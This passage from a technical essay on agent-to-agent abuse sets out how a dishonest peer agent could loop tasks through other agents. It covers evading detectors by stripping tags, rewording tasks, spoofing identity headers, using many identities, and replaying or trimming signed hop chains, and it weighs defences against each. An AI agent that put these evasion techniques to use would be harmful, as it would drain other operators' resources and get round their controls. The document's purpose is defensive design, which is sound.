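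C's obvious response is to remove the tag. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with CDN customers who deleted loop-detection headers, and proposed hiding the header's name. The CDN encrypts a keyword together with a random number and uses the result as the name. It then decrypts the header names in each incoming request and looks for the keyword. A customer can't write a rule to delete a header whose name changes every time. Chen and colleagues built this for the web server Nginx, but noted that it fails if another CDN lets customers list the headers to keep and drops all the others.

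C's agent has much the same effect as a list of headers to keep, because anything it doesn't copy into its new request disappears, however well A hid it. A could put the tag where the work seems to need it, for example as a booking reference in the task text. Honest agents that rewrite requests would then keep the tag more often, but C can leave out any reference that A doesn't require from new customers.

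If incoming requests carry no tag, A can compare their content with the tasks it recently sent out. Exact matching catches only copies, so a better method is to extract the facts that the work depends on, such as the cities, dates, number of travellers and price limit, and look for the same combination. A could also use a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

Rewording weakens all of these methods. C can have a language model translate the task, split it into three smaller questions, or mix it with invented ones. The facts are harder to remove than the wording, because C needs them to get a useful answer. But if C only wants to waste A's money, it can move the dates by a day. Looser matching catches more of these variations but also more coincidences, such as honest travellers asking about the same city in the week of a large conference. A match on content is therefore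 a reason to withhold outgoing calls or apply a smaller quota, but weak grounds for refusing a peer altogether.

### When throttling hits innocent customers

Chen and colleagues also suggested that a CDN could monitor traffic from each source address or customer and restrict any that exceeded a threshold. In a gentler version, the CDN uses a redirect to ask the sender to try again. Browsers normally follow redirects automatically, so real visitors still get the page. All the CDNs in the tests passed the redirect back without following it, which ended the loop. The method doesn't help against dam flooding, where most of the traffic is in the responses. It also relies on the CDNs' fixed behaviour, whereas C can program its agent to follow redirects.

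Cloudflare told the researchers that it already limited simultaneous connections from each source address and slowed down sources that exceeded the limit. It worried about greylisting, its term for a side effect in which an attacker could push another CDN's addresses over the limit and cause Cloudflare to slow down every innocent customer whose traffic came through that CDN.

The same thing can happen to B, which sends requests to A under one credential on behalf of many customers. If C places enough orders with B, it can use up B's quota, and A will then refuse requests from B's honest customers. Chen and colleagues recommend counting by account instead of by address. This works when each customer has an account with the provider that applies the limit, but B's customers have accounts with B, not with A. A could issue B separate credentials for different kinds of work, so that price comparisons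 can't use up the quota for confirmed bookings, but A would still depend on B to use them properly.

The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with many accounts can get around such limits. They still recommended rate limits because needing extra accounts makes an attack more work to run. Alibaba chose monitoring and rate limiting in response to their report.

### Limits in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

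Operators can use the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of security controls for running agents, instead of writing these controls from scratch. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced it in April. The toolkit has two separate rate limiters, both token buckets. One works inside the software that runs the agents and gives each agent a quota based on its privilege level (Microsoft, *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*). The other works at the network service, where a request needs a token from both its sender's bucket and one shared by all senders. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, gives the network limiter's default settings.

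| Default limit | Refill rate | Capacity | Most requests in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted agent, inside the runtime | 5 a second | 10 | 18,010 |
| Standard agent, inside the runtime | 20 a second | 40 | 72,040 |
| One agent, at the network service | 10 a second | 20 | 36,020 |
| All agents together, at the network service | 100 a second | 200 | 360,200 |

These defaults may suit quick tool calls, but they are far too high for A, which may pay for several model calls to answer one request. Microsoft's A2A tutorial uses a sample cap of 30 requests a minute, one-twentieth of the network service's default for one agent.

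The draft specification also describes a monitor that quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 calls in 60 seconds, 20 failures in a row, or 10 attempts to use a capability it doesn't have. A peer that sends requests as fast as its bucket allows would exceed the call limit after about eight seconds, so an operator who applies both controls to the same traffic should make their limits consistent. The monitor also counts failures regardless of cause, so if A's own database breaks down, honest peers could reach 20 failures in a row and be quarantined.

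The network limiter has a more serious weakness if an operator installs it without authentication. It reads the sender's identity from a request header that the sender writes, so C could enter B's identifier and use up B's quota. Requests without the header all count as "anonymous" and share one bucket, so a single busy caller can lock out the others. A's gateway should set the header to the identity it authenticated, overwriting whatever the sender wrote. The specification forbids using a peer's self-reported trust score, but the test requests in Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention* include both the score and the identifier, so an operator who copies the example needs to replace both.

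The same tutorial sets up a feedback-loop detector that checks messages within a 60-second window and ends a conversation after five retries. In the test, one agent keeps demanding that another try harder. The detector should catch two honest agents stuck in an argument, but C could probably avoid it by waiting longer between messages or opening a new conversation, since the detector takes the conversation's identifier as an input.

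### Admission rules in the Agent Control Protocol

A token bucket treats all requests alike unless the operator makes some use more tokens than others. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an admission system whose decisions also depend on what a request would do. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the context, the sender's history, and repetition. A payment starts at 35 and a read of public data at 0. By default, the system approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score 40 to 69 to a person for review, and denies those that score 70 or higher.

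The repetition rules count how often the same agent has requested the same action on the same resource. Three earlier requests within five minutes add 15 points, and exceeding a set number of requests within 60 seconds adds another 20. After three denials in ten minutes, the system refuses all requests from that agent for a cooling-off period.

In one experiment, an agent sent 500 financial requests that each scored 35. A version of the system without memory approved all 500. The full version approved 2, then began sending requests for review, and was issuing denials after 11 requests. An admission check therefore needs to remember earlier requests, but a simple token bucket also does that. With a review stage, C could flood A's human reviewers with borderline requests, so A would need a quota for reviews too.

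Fernandez also found a problem with how the system grouped requests. An earlier version counted all of an agent's requests together, so 11 harmless reads were enough to change the decision on an unrelated transfer from review to denial. The current version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, action and resource. This is fairer to honest agents with varied work, but it makes repetition easier to hide. When Fernandez replayed requests with small changes to the resource field, they did not trigger the repetition rule.

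C's questions about travel dates would be a particularly poor fit for this system. They only read public data, so they start at 0, and the two repetition rules add at most 35 points. Unless the context or the sender's history adds more, the system approves them however often C asks. In another experiment, an attacker who knew the formula sent 20 requests that each scored 0, and the system approved them all. The score measures how dangerous an action is, but C's loop does damage by repeating harmless actions. A could protect payments and bookings with the protocol, but it would still need a plain quota on everything that arrives under C's credential.

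Deciding whether to allow a request takes less than a microsecond, so a limiter's speed depends mostly on where it keeps its counts. Fernandez measured 920,000 requests a second with counts in memory, but only 470 with a 5-millisecond delay in reaching them. If an operator keeps quotas in a distant database, the limiter could become the bottleneck during an attack.

Fernandez checked the rules with a model checker, a program that checks every state a simplified version of a system can reach for violations. With two agents, it covered about 4.29 billion distinct states and found no violation of 11 safety rules. The check covered only runs of limited length and left out agents that coordinate an attack. The simplified version also omitted the points for context and history, and its repetition counts never expired. This is good evidence that the core logic applies its rules consistently. It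 doesn't show that the rules would stop C, especially since the system counts each identity separately and one owner may have many.

### Third parties and busy honest peers

Boundary limits protect A and, to some extent, the agents that A calls, but they can't stop the work that C causes elsewhere. Suppose A sends one request to B, B passes part of it to C, and C turns that part into a thousand requests to other companies. A sees only one call go out and one answer come back. A's cap on outgoing requests limits how often its requests can set this off, but not how many requests C sends each time. Each of those companies has to enforce limits at its own boundary, and C could send them the same requests without A's help.

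A's limits also don't distinguish a busy honest peer from an abusive one. Suppose B is booking hotels for a conference and sends A 400 questions about travel dates in ten minutes. With a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 30 a minute, A admits at most 320 of them and refuses at least 80. If C sent 400 pointless questions in the same pattern, A would treat them the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of ordinary rate limiters, which count requests per user. When one agent calls a second, which calls a third, a single legitimate task can produce many requests, and a limiter can't limit them without also blocking real work.

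The criticism that a quota burdens honest peers is fair, but it doesn't show that the quota fails. A can reduce the burden by publishing its limits, telling refused peers when to try again, and setting the bucket's capacity to match the bursts its regular partners send. B can also ask for a larger quota before the conference, but C can make the same request with an equally plausible reason, and A cannot tell from its traffic counts which of them is telling the truth.

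## Deciding who is charged when identities are cheap

A has to count traffic under some name, but one party can hold many names. The token bucket described earlier limits C to 1,820 requests an hour under one credential. If credentials are free, C can create 100 of them and send 182,000 requests an hour, even though each bucket works correctly. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to escape limits set for each identity.

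A new bucket starts with 20 tokens, so C can send 20 requests under one key, discard it, and switch to the next without waiting for a refill. With 10,000 keys, C can send 200,000 requests as fast as A can receive them. Starting new buckets empty would barely help, because at 30 tokens a minute they fill in 40 seconds.

### Douceur's argument

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer on an open network can tell whether two identities belong to two different parties. The paper was about peer-to-peer systems that give copies of a file or a task to several strangers for safety, which gives no protection if all the strangers are the same party. A computer can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other parties that vouch for the stranger. Douceur proved four results about how little testing and vouching achieve without an authority.

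Two identities can directly prove they are separate only by doing something one party could not do alone. For example, A could give every identity its own hard puzzle and a minute to solve it. But A has to make the puzzle easy enough for the weakest honest peer it wants to admit. If C has 50 times that peer's computing power, C can solve 50 puzzles in the minute and pass as 50 peers.

A would also have to test all its peers at the same time. If it tests them as they arrive, C can solve a puzzle under one name, then reuse the same hardware for any number of other names. Peer agents arrive at all hours, so A can't avoid testing them this way.

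Vouching has similar problems. If A accepts any newcomer that three accepted peers vouch for, three dishonest peers can bring in as many false identities as they like. Even if all the existing peers are honest, they need to run their tests at the same time. Otherwise, with 12 honest peers, C can present a different identity to each group of three and get four identities accepted, using no more hardware than one ordinary peer.

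Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, a system can prevent one party from posing as many only if all parties have nearly equal resources, identities are tested simultaneously across the whole system, and each newcomer has more parties vouching for it than there are faulty parties. A large open network is unlikely to meet these conditions. The proofs also assume that the network delivers every message, which favors the defender.

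A doesn't need to know exactly who is who, as long as it can handle the total load. If C can get at most four identities, A can divide the quota it would have given one party by four, so that 30 requests a minute becomes 7.5. This also cuts every honest peer's quota to a quarter. If C can create unlimited identities, no quota per identity is small enough to limit the total load.

An authority can solve the problem only if it gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure this, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. These checks can be expensive and slow, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

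### Which unit to charge

A can set its quotas per key, agent, domain, organisation or paying customer. The table uses an assumed price of $10 a year for a domain.

| Unit A charges | What an honest newcomer must do | What C needs for 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Generate a key, which is free and almost instant | 100 keys, also free |
| Agent | Publish an Agent Card or a key file at a web address | 100 files on one server |
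| Domain | Register a name and run a web server | $1,000 a year |
| Organisation | Supply company records and wait for someone to check them | 100 registered companies, or stolen company identities |
| Paying customer | Set up a payment method and pay | 100 payment accounts and the price of every request |

Some proposals for agent networks use the unit that is easiest to create as an agent's official identity. *Internet Agent Communication Protocol* (Gebauer, 2026) defines an agent's identity as a 32-byte public key. Anyone can check a signature against the key without asking an authority, but a program can also create thousands of identities in a second.

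A domain costs money, but C may find it a bargain. If each request costs A one cent and A admits 43,220 requests a day from each domain, a $10 domain lets C cause $432 of costs on the first day. A can compare the price of a new identity with the damage it allows:

*largest loss per identity = requests admitted × cost per request*

To keep its loss at or below the $10 C spends, A should admit no more than 1,000 requests from a new domain before it reviews the account. C might still be willing to spend $10 to cost A $10, but it can't make A lose more than that.

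If A charges by domain, it should normally charge the registered name and ignore any subdomain, because the owner of a domain can create any number of subdomains for free. This is hard on small operators who share a domain. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, notes that many people run agents from home networks or temporary cloud machines and have no stable web address. Singh proposes that a hosting company publish their public keys, preferably under a separate subdomain for each tenant. If A charges the registered name, one abusive tenant can use up the quota for everyone at that host. If A charges each subdomain or key instead, C can get as many quotas as the host's enrolment rules allow.

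Singh would require these hosts to publish how they check tenants. A host might check only that a tenant holds the private key, or it might also check that the tenant controls a domain, or verify the tenant's legal identity. A could give each tenant a separate quota if the host checks legal identity, and make all the tenants share one quota if the host checks only keys.

Organisations are harder for C to create, but a quota per organisation excludes hobbyists and can be too small for a large company with many agents. Trujillo (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*, proposes certificates that include an organisation number checked by a certificate authority (a body that vouches for the owners of keys). In this scheme, an organisation must sign a grant before another organisation's agents can start agents from its approved template. The grant caps how many may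 run at once. A could similarly limit requests by giving C's company one quota, however many agents it runs. The company would then have to divide the quota among its own teams.

### What current identity checks prove

**Mutual TLS** authenticates both ends of a connection. On an ordinary secure website, only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the caller also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. This gives A a dependable name for the immediate sender. If a shared gateway opens the connection, A has authenticated only the gateway. How far A can rely on the name depends on what the certificate authority checked before issuing the certificate.

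Trujillo's draft describes how an agent could create as many identities as it likes by issuing certificates to child agents, if a configuration mistake marked it as a certificate authority in its own certificate. The child certificates would all have valid signatures and trace back to the trusted root. The draft therefore requires receivers to refuse any agent certificate that doesn't explicitly bar the agent from issuing certificates. Trujillo writes that even a certificate that passes all the draft's checks "establishes identity only".

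A signed A2A Agent Card lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it names. C can sign 100 cards for 100 agents on its own domain, and all will pass this check. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, adds an Agent Badge, a signed credential that can contain the card. Each identifier has one badge, but an owner may have many identifiers, and AGNTCY also allows organisations to issue identities to themselves. Checking a badge establishes where it came from, and AGNTCY treats trusting its issuer as a separate decision.

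**HTTP message signatures** cover individual requests. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, which develops ways for automated web clients to identify themselves, adopted a draft on them in September 2026. As Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it, the check has four steps:

1. The sender publishes its public keys at a secure web address.
2. It signs each request with a private key and includes the web address in a header.
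3. The receiver fetches the keys from that address, or uses a saved copy.
4. If one of the keys verifies the signature, the receiver attributes the request to that address.

A then knows that someone with a key published at that address signed the parts of the request that the signature covers. It doesn't know who runs the agent or whether the agent is honest. Meunier and Major suggest limiting request rates by address, but they don't try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and starting another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

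A can still charge the wrong party if it looks up keys without also checking which address published them. C could then sign with its own key, name B's address in the header, and have A deduct the request from B's quota. B couldn't stop this by changing its keys, because A would never fetch B's key file. Meunier and Major therefore require receivers to look up the address and the key together.

Someone who copies one of B's signed requests to A may also be able to resend it. In the draft's minimum form, the signature covers only the name of the receiving server, so it remains valid for any other request to that server until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the message body unless the sender adds a digest, a short code computed from the body. In A2A the task is in the body, so A should require a digest, a lifetime of about a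 minute, and a one-time number that it rejects if reused. Singh's implementation uses a 60-second lifetime by default, but Singh had not seen any receiver check the one-time numbers.

Checking a signature can also require A to send a request. If C names 10,000 different addresses, A may try to fetch 10,000 key files. A should count these fetches against a quota for unknown senders and limit the size and duration of each one.

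Any of these methods prevents C from using B's name, and A needs that protection before it can give B a larger quota. But C can still pass the check 100 times under 100 names, so a different measure has to make it hard to get that many names.

### Making identities or requests cost something

**Verified accounts** make new identities harder to get by requiring proof at sign-up. Most of the providers that Chen and colleagues tested required only an email address, which is a very low barrier. Requiring a phone number, a payment card or company records would raise it, but honest newcomers would face the same requirement, and some can't supply the documents. Manual checks also prevent an agent from finding A in a directory and doing business with it a minute later.

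A refundable deposit can be cheaper for honest peers. Suppose A asks for $50 and returns it when the account closes. An honest peer loses only the use of the money until then, while C must tie up $5,000 to run 100 accounts. A deposit also avoids the problem Douceur found with testing peers one at a time, which is that C can solve a puzzle for one account and then reuse the same computer for the next. C can't reuse $50 while A is still holding it.

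C might get all its deposits back, though, because it may not have broken any rule if each account stays within its quota. A could keep the deposits anyway, but honest newcomers would then worry about losing theirs. Gebauer proposes a challenge period before an agent loses its stake, which requires someone to collect evidence and settle disputes. A deposit is therefore more useful as a limit on how many accounts C can hold at once than as a fine.

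**Payment per request** makes the number of identities almost irrelevant. If each request costs A one cent and A charges at least that much for it, C pays the same for 1,000 requests under one name as under 100 names.

Payment can also make a loop unprofitable for C, even though B is paying C. In each lap, C pays A, A pays B, and B pays C. Let *p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ and *p*꜀ be the prices that the three agents charge, and let *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be A's and B's own costs. If A and B each charge enough to cover their own costs and the next agent's price, then

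*p*ₐ ≥ *c*ₐ + *p*ᵦ and *p*ᵦ ≥ *c*ᵦ + *p*꜀, so *p*ₐ − *p*꜀ ≥ *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ.

C therefore loses at least as much on each lap as A and B spend on their own work. But if A charges a low flat fee and then pays B more than it collected, C may profit from every lap. A's prices should cover the outgoing calls a request can cause.

Paying customers can still fill A's capacity, so A needs its overall limit even if every request is profitable. Requiring payment also excludes peers that can't pay, and a thief with stolen cards can spend someone else's money. For very small requests, the payment fees may exceed the price, so A could sell credits in larger amounts.

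**Proof of work** replaces money with computing time. In Douceur's example, the receiver gives the sender a random value, and the sender looks for data to add to it so that the combined data has a hash ending in *n* zero bits. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the only practical way to find additions that produce a suitable one is trial and error. Each extra zero bit doubles the sender's expected work, but the receiver can still check the answer with a single computation.

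In a 2004 paper, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton examined proposals to make people solve a puzzle for each email they send. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers used hijacked computers, and got similar answers. Data from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop a significant number of honest senders from sending their usual amount of email.

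Liu and Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that a receiver can give easy puzzles to senders with good records and hard ones to senders with bad records. This answers the objection for established peers. But C's new key has no record, and neither does an honest newcomer's key, so A would have to give both the same puzzle.

The cost of running a language model makes the objection stronger for A than it was for email. Suppose a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour. A puzzle that costs the sender one cent, which is what A spends on one request, would keep that core busy for 12 minutes. Few honest peers would wait that long to ask about travel dates, and C could rent many cores or use faster hardware. A one-second puzzle is still useful for protecting steps that cost A less, such as fetching a stranger's keys, but it costs the sender far less than A spends on the model call.

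### Staying within a quota anonymously

Some honest peers have good reasons not to identify themselves. A company that asks A about trips may not want A to work out the company's plans from them. Cloudflare has proposed using anonymous credentials to limit AI agents without identifying their users or tracking them from one request to the next.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, combine two kinds of proof. One shows that an outside body, called an attester, has approved the client. The other is an anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC), which Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, define as a credential that a client can present a fixed number of times without the server being able to link the uses. With A as the server, the process would work like this:

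1. The client registers with an attester, which applies its own admission rule and gives the client a signed attestation.
2. The client sends A a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid attestation. Such a proof convinces A that the statement is true without revealing the attestation.
3. The proof includes a code tied to the attestation, A's domain name and the current time window. If the client tries to use the attestation twice in one window, A sees the same code again and refuses.
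4. A gives the client a credential that is good for, say, 60 requests.
5. For each request, the client proves that the credential is valid and includes a tag that it can't use again.

The tags enforce the limit. As Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, sets out, each tag is

*t* = (*k* + *i*)⁻¹ · *H*(context),

where *k* is a secret number in the credential, *i* is a counter, and *H* turns a public description of the context into a point on an elliptic curve. The client proves that it used the right *k* and that *i* lies between 0 and 59, but reveals neither. The 60 permitted counters give 60 tags that look unrelated to A. For request 61 in the same context, the client has to use one of the counters again, which produces a tag A has already seen.

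The cryptography guarantees one quota per attestation, but the attester decides how many attestations C can get. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that an attester could, for example, verify that a company exists or charge it $100. At $100 each, 100 attestations cost C $10,000. If the attester asks only for an email address, C can get 100 for almost nothing and make 6,000 requests in each window instead of 60. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can obtain several credentials if registration is cheap.

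Anonymity also makes it harder for A to notice the abuse. A can't use the credentials to link C's requests, block C alone, or give C a lower limit than the attester's other clients. A can stop accepting the attester's credentials, but this also shuts out its honest clients. A cap on total requests from the attester's clients is less drastic, but C could use up much of it.

The design isn't ready for A to rely on. Rescorla and Barnes describe it as an early draft without significant security analysis, and the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC in July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group couldn't find an attractive version that would prevent quantum computers from linking uses. Patton explains that a quantum computer could recover *k* + *i* from each tag.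 One client's values would all lie within 60 of each other, so an observer could group its requests.

*Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a February 2026 draft by Schlesinger and Katz, avoids this weakness. A client receives a token containing, for example, 500 credits and a serial number that the issuer can't see. To spend 20 credits, the client reveals the serial number and proves that the token holds at least 20. The issuer checks that nobody has used the number before, then issues a new token for the remaining 480 without learning the balance. A could charge one credit for a question about dates and 20 for a whole trip. Patton notes that a quantum attacker could forge these tokens but still couldn't link a client's spending to the token it was issued. The issuer still has to decide who gets the first 500 credits, because if they are free, C will ask for them under 100 names.

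### A shared pool for strangers

A can avoid counting C's identities by putting all unknown senders in one pool. Suppose A can afford 1,000 requests a minute. It could divide them as follows:

| Sender | Unit A charges | Limit per unit | Limit for the whole group, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Key | 5 a minute | 50 |
| Controls a domain | Registered domain | 10 a minute, and 1,000 in total before a review | 150 |
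| Verified organisation or depositor | Organisation or deposit | 30 a minute | 300 |
| A's own users and partners such as B | Account or contract | Agreed individually | 500 |

If all unknown senders share a token bucket with a capacity of 50, they can make at most 3,050 requests in an hour between them, whether C has 100 keys or a million. When each key had its own quota, C could make 182,000 with 100 keys. The limit of 5 per key won't stop C, which needs only ten keys to empty the bucket, but it does stop a single honest but faulty peer from using all of it.

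The pool's size determines how much A can lose to strangers. At one cent a request, 50 requests a minute cost up to $720 a day. To limit this loss to $100 a day, A should set the pool to about 7 requests a minute. A can also lower the cost of each request by answering strangers without calling other agents.

C can pay to join the second group, but the group's limit prevents C from using the capacity reserved for organisations and partners. Using up that limit for a full day takes 216,000 requests. At 1,000 requests per domain, C would need 216 domains and spend $2,160, which is also what the requests cost A.

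Honest newcomers suffer most when the shared pool is full. If C sends 950 requests a minute, honest strangers send 50, and A admits 50 at random, only 5% of the honest requests get through. A can't use keys to tell the honest strangers from C, because C's keys are just as valid. It can tell every sender it refuses that they can leave the pool by proving control of a domain, leaving a deposit or paying for the request. An honest newcomer has to do this once, while C has to repeat it for each identity it adds.

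## Using signatures to make claimed depth checkable

Once A can tie signatures to known parties, it can ask a peer for evidence of the depth it claims. Network engineers have tried several ways to provide such evidence. The simplest is a counter that needs only one signature for the whole chain.

### A counter that C cannot lower

In an ad hoc wireless network, nearby devices relay one another's messages because there are no fixed routers. Devices prefer the route with the fewest hops, so a dishonest device can draw traffic to itself by underreporting its hop count. C similarly gains by underreporting depth, because a low depth keeps its loop going.

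Two protocols from 2002, SEAD and SAODV, protect the count with a hash chain. Anyone who has *x* can compute its hash *h*(*x*), but nobody can practically work back from *h*(*x*) to *x*. Applying *h* three times gives *h*³(*x*). Guerrero Zapata and Asokan (2002), in *Securing Ad hoc Routing Protocols*, describe the SAODV version, which would work like this with a depth limit of 5:

1. A picks a random secret *s* for the task and computes *T* = *h*⁵(*s*). It signs *T* together with the task's identifier and sends both along with the request.
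2. A request at depth *i* carries the number *i* and the value *h*ⁱ(*s*). A therefore sends *h*(*s*) to B, and B hashes it once more and sends *h*²(*s*) to C.
3. Each receiver hashes the value another 5 − *i* times and checks that the result equals *T*.

An honest C would send *h*³(*s*) to A, which would hash it twice more and get *T*. C can also compute *h*⁴(*s*) and *h*⁵(*s*), so it can exaggerate the depth. But to claim a depth of 1 it would need *h*(*s*), which it can't get from *h*²(*s*) without reversing the hash.

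SEAD needs fewer signatures because it uses one long hash chain for many routing updates. Each new update uses values closer to the secret, so a device that receives a new value can compute all the older ones. This is harmless in routing because devices ignore outdated updates. But A may have many tasks open at once, and a peer could use the value from a new task to claim a very low depth in an older one. A therefore needs a separate secret for each task.

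In both protocols, as their designers knew, a dishonest device could still pass on the value it received without hashing it. Hu, Johnson and Perrig (2003), in *SEAD*, call this same-distance fraud. Their remedy, the hash tree chain, gives every device its own value at each distance. B would reveal only B's value for depth 2. From it, C could compute the values for depth 3, including C's own, but not C's value for depth 2, so C would have to add its hop. The method needs a list of all the devices in advance, so it suits a small network better than an open market of agents.

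Neither version stops C from reusing a saved value. The table shows the depth in each request if A and B check the value but remember nothing about earlier requests.

| What C does | A→B | B→C | C→A | A→B | B→C | C→A | A→B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts honestly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | Stops after 5 forwards |
| Passes on each value unchanged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Stops after 7 forwards |
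| Always sends the lowest value it has received | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Never stops |
| Does the same against a hash tree chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Never stops |

If C has several identities, it can use the lowest value that any of them received. In routing, a saved value soon becomes useless because the destination keeps issuing updates with higher sequence numbers, and devices prefer the newest. A task has no newer version to replace it, so C's saved value works until the task expires. Hu and colleagues show that SEAD prevents routing loops unless the loop contains an attacker, as C's loop always does.

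### Building a signed hop chain

A also can't learn from a hash chain which agents are on the path. Guerrero Zapata and Asokan considered having each device sign the message and name the next one, but they thought this would take too much computation for the devices of 2002. It is practical for AI agents, because a signature takes far less time than a model call.

A signed hop chain is a record to which each agent on the path adds a signed entry naming itself and the next agent. In the scenario, the first three entries are

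*e*₁ = Sign_A(task identifier, expiry time, next agent B)

*e*₂ = Sign_B(task identifier, hash of *e*₁, next agent C)

*e*₃ = Sign_C(task identifier, hash of *e*₂, next agent A),

where Sign_X stands for the listed fields together with X's signature over them. When A receives the chain from C, it makes these checks:

1. The chain has no more than 5 entries.
2. The last entry names A, and the sender that A authenticated signed it.
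3. A root that A accepts signed the first entry.
4. Every signature is valid, each signer is the agent named in the entry before, and each entry contains the correct hash of the one before.
5. The task identifier is the same throughout, and the chain has not expired.

The number of entries is the claimed depth. A should count them before verifying any signatures, because counting takes almost no computation and C could otherwise make A verify thousands of signatures.

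### Attacks on the chain

**Removing entries** fails. By the end of the second lap, C holds five entries: A→B, B→C, C→A, A→B and B→C. If C deleted the middle three, leaving A→B and B→C, each sender would still match the previous recipient. But the remaining B→C entry contains a hash of the second A→B entry, so A would notice the gap. C can't correct the hash without B's key.

C can get the same short chain without forgery by **replaying an earlier prefix**. C received a valid two-entry chain on the first lap and can keep a copy. On every later lap, it discards the long chain, adds a new C→A entry to the old copy, and sends A the resulting three-entry chain. This chain passes all five of A's checks. The depths in the requests are the same as in the last row of the table, so the loop never ends.

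A can catch this replay by refusing every chain that contains its own name, because every copy C can have from this loop includes that name. But if A wants to answer C's question about travel dates once, it has to remember that it already has, since the chain looks the same each time.

**Branching** doesn't break any depth rule. C can make a thousand copies of the chain it received from B and add a third entry to each, naming a different agent every time. All thousand chains are valid and have a depth of 3. C can also send A a thousand requests with the same chain. A has to count requests by task to notice.

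**Hiding hops** takes two colluding agents. Suppose C passes the task to D through ten other agents that sign nothing. C signs an entry naming D, and D signs the next one, naming A. The chain then shows one hop from C to D instead of eleven. C could also share its private key with D, so that D could sign as C and not appear in the chain.

**Starting a fresh chain** is the easiest attack. C makes up a new task identifier and signs a first entry that names A. The chain then has one validly signed entry and no entries from A or B. C may also have honest reasons to start chains, since a price-comparison service can have its own users.

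### What BGPsec achieves by naming the next hop

The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Each announcement lists the networks it has passed through. Routers generally prefer short lists, so a dishonest network can attract traffic by shortening the list. BGPsec adds signatures to prevent this.

The IETF's *BGPsec Protocol Specification* (RFC 8205, 2017) requires each network to sign a route announcement before passing it to another network. The signature covers the addresses, all the earlier entries and signatures, and the next network's number. If the signatures are valid, the receiver knows that each listed network chose to pass the announcement to the next one on the list.

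If an entry didn't name the next network, a dishonest network could cut its neighbour out of the chain. In the scenario, B sends C a chain that begins with A's entry. If that entry didn't name B, C could remove B's entry and put its own directly after A's, as if A had called C. Because A's signature covers B's name, the next entry has to come from B. A stranger who steals the chain can't use it either, because no entry names the stranger as the next agent.

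BGPsec can't detect collusion. In the IETF specification's example, one network signs an announcement for a second network that isn't its neighbour and sends it through a tunnel. The second network signs it and passes it on, so the path looks as though the two were directly connected. The specification puts this attack outside the protocol's scope. Guerrero Zapata and Asokan had similarly concluded that even a signature from every device in a wireless network would not prevent tunnelling.

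BGPsec also lets some participants set their own hop count to 0. A route server, for example, helps networks exchange announcements without carrying their traffic, so it may not want to lengthen the path. A receiver two or more hops away can't tell whether a zero is legitimate. Operators of agents should therefore count every entry as one hop, including those from gateways.

A signature in BGPsec also doesn't show that the earlier signatures are valid, because a network may pass on an announcement that failed its own checks. A should likewise verify the whole chain itself, even if it comes from B.

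### Why the chain gives only a lower bound

Suppose that a chain has *n* entries and that A's checks all succeed. Nobody can sign for an honest agent without its key, so each entry from an honest agent records a handover that really took place. If the dishonest agents' entries also record real handovers, the task has made at least *n* hops, and

true depth ≥ number of valid entries.

Replays, hidden hops and fresh chains increase the true depth without adding entries. A dishonest agent could instead inflate the number of entries by listing fake handovers between its own identities. But those entries would only bring C closer to the limit, so A doesn't need to guard against them.

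A can therefore confidently refuse a chain with 6 entries, because the sender itself is reporting a depth over the limit. But if the chain has 3 entries, the true depth could be 3 or 300. More signatures wouldn't change this, because C chooses which signed entries to present and can leave out any that would count against it.

### What an upper bound requires

To limit how long a task can continue, A also needs control over who may start a chain and honest agents that remember the tasks they have handled.

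If each of *N* honest agents accepts at most *q* requests for the same task, together they accept at most *Nq*, whichever prefix C presents and however many hops it hides. In the scenario, *N* is 2. If *q* is 1, B accepts A's first request and A accepts one question from C. If A then calls B again for the task, B refuses, so the loop ends on the fourth forward.

A limit of one request per task is too strict for some honest work. A might need B to book hotels in two cities, or to retry after a lost connection. A and B could set *q* to 5, and together they would still handle at most 10 requests for one task. Dishonest agents could keep passing the task among themselves forever, but they would use their own resources to do it.

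Remembering tasks takes little storage. An agent can forget a task once its chain has expired, because it would then refuse the chain anyway. At 1,000 requests a minute and a chain lifetime of 30 minutes, A would need to remember at most 30,000 tasks. With a 32-byte identifier for each, that takes about 1 MB.

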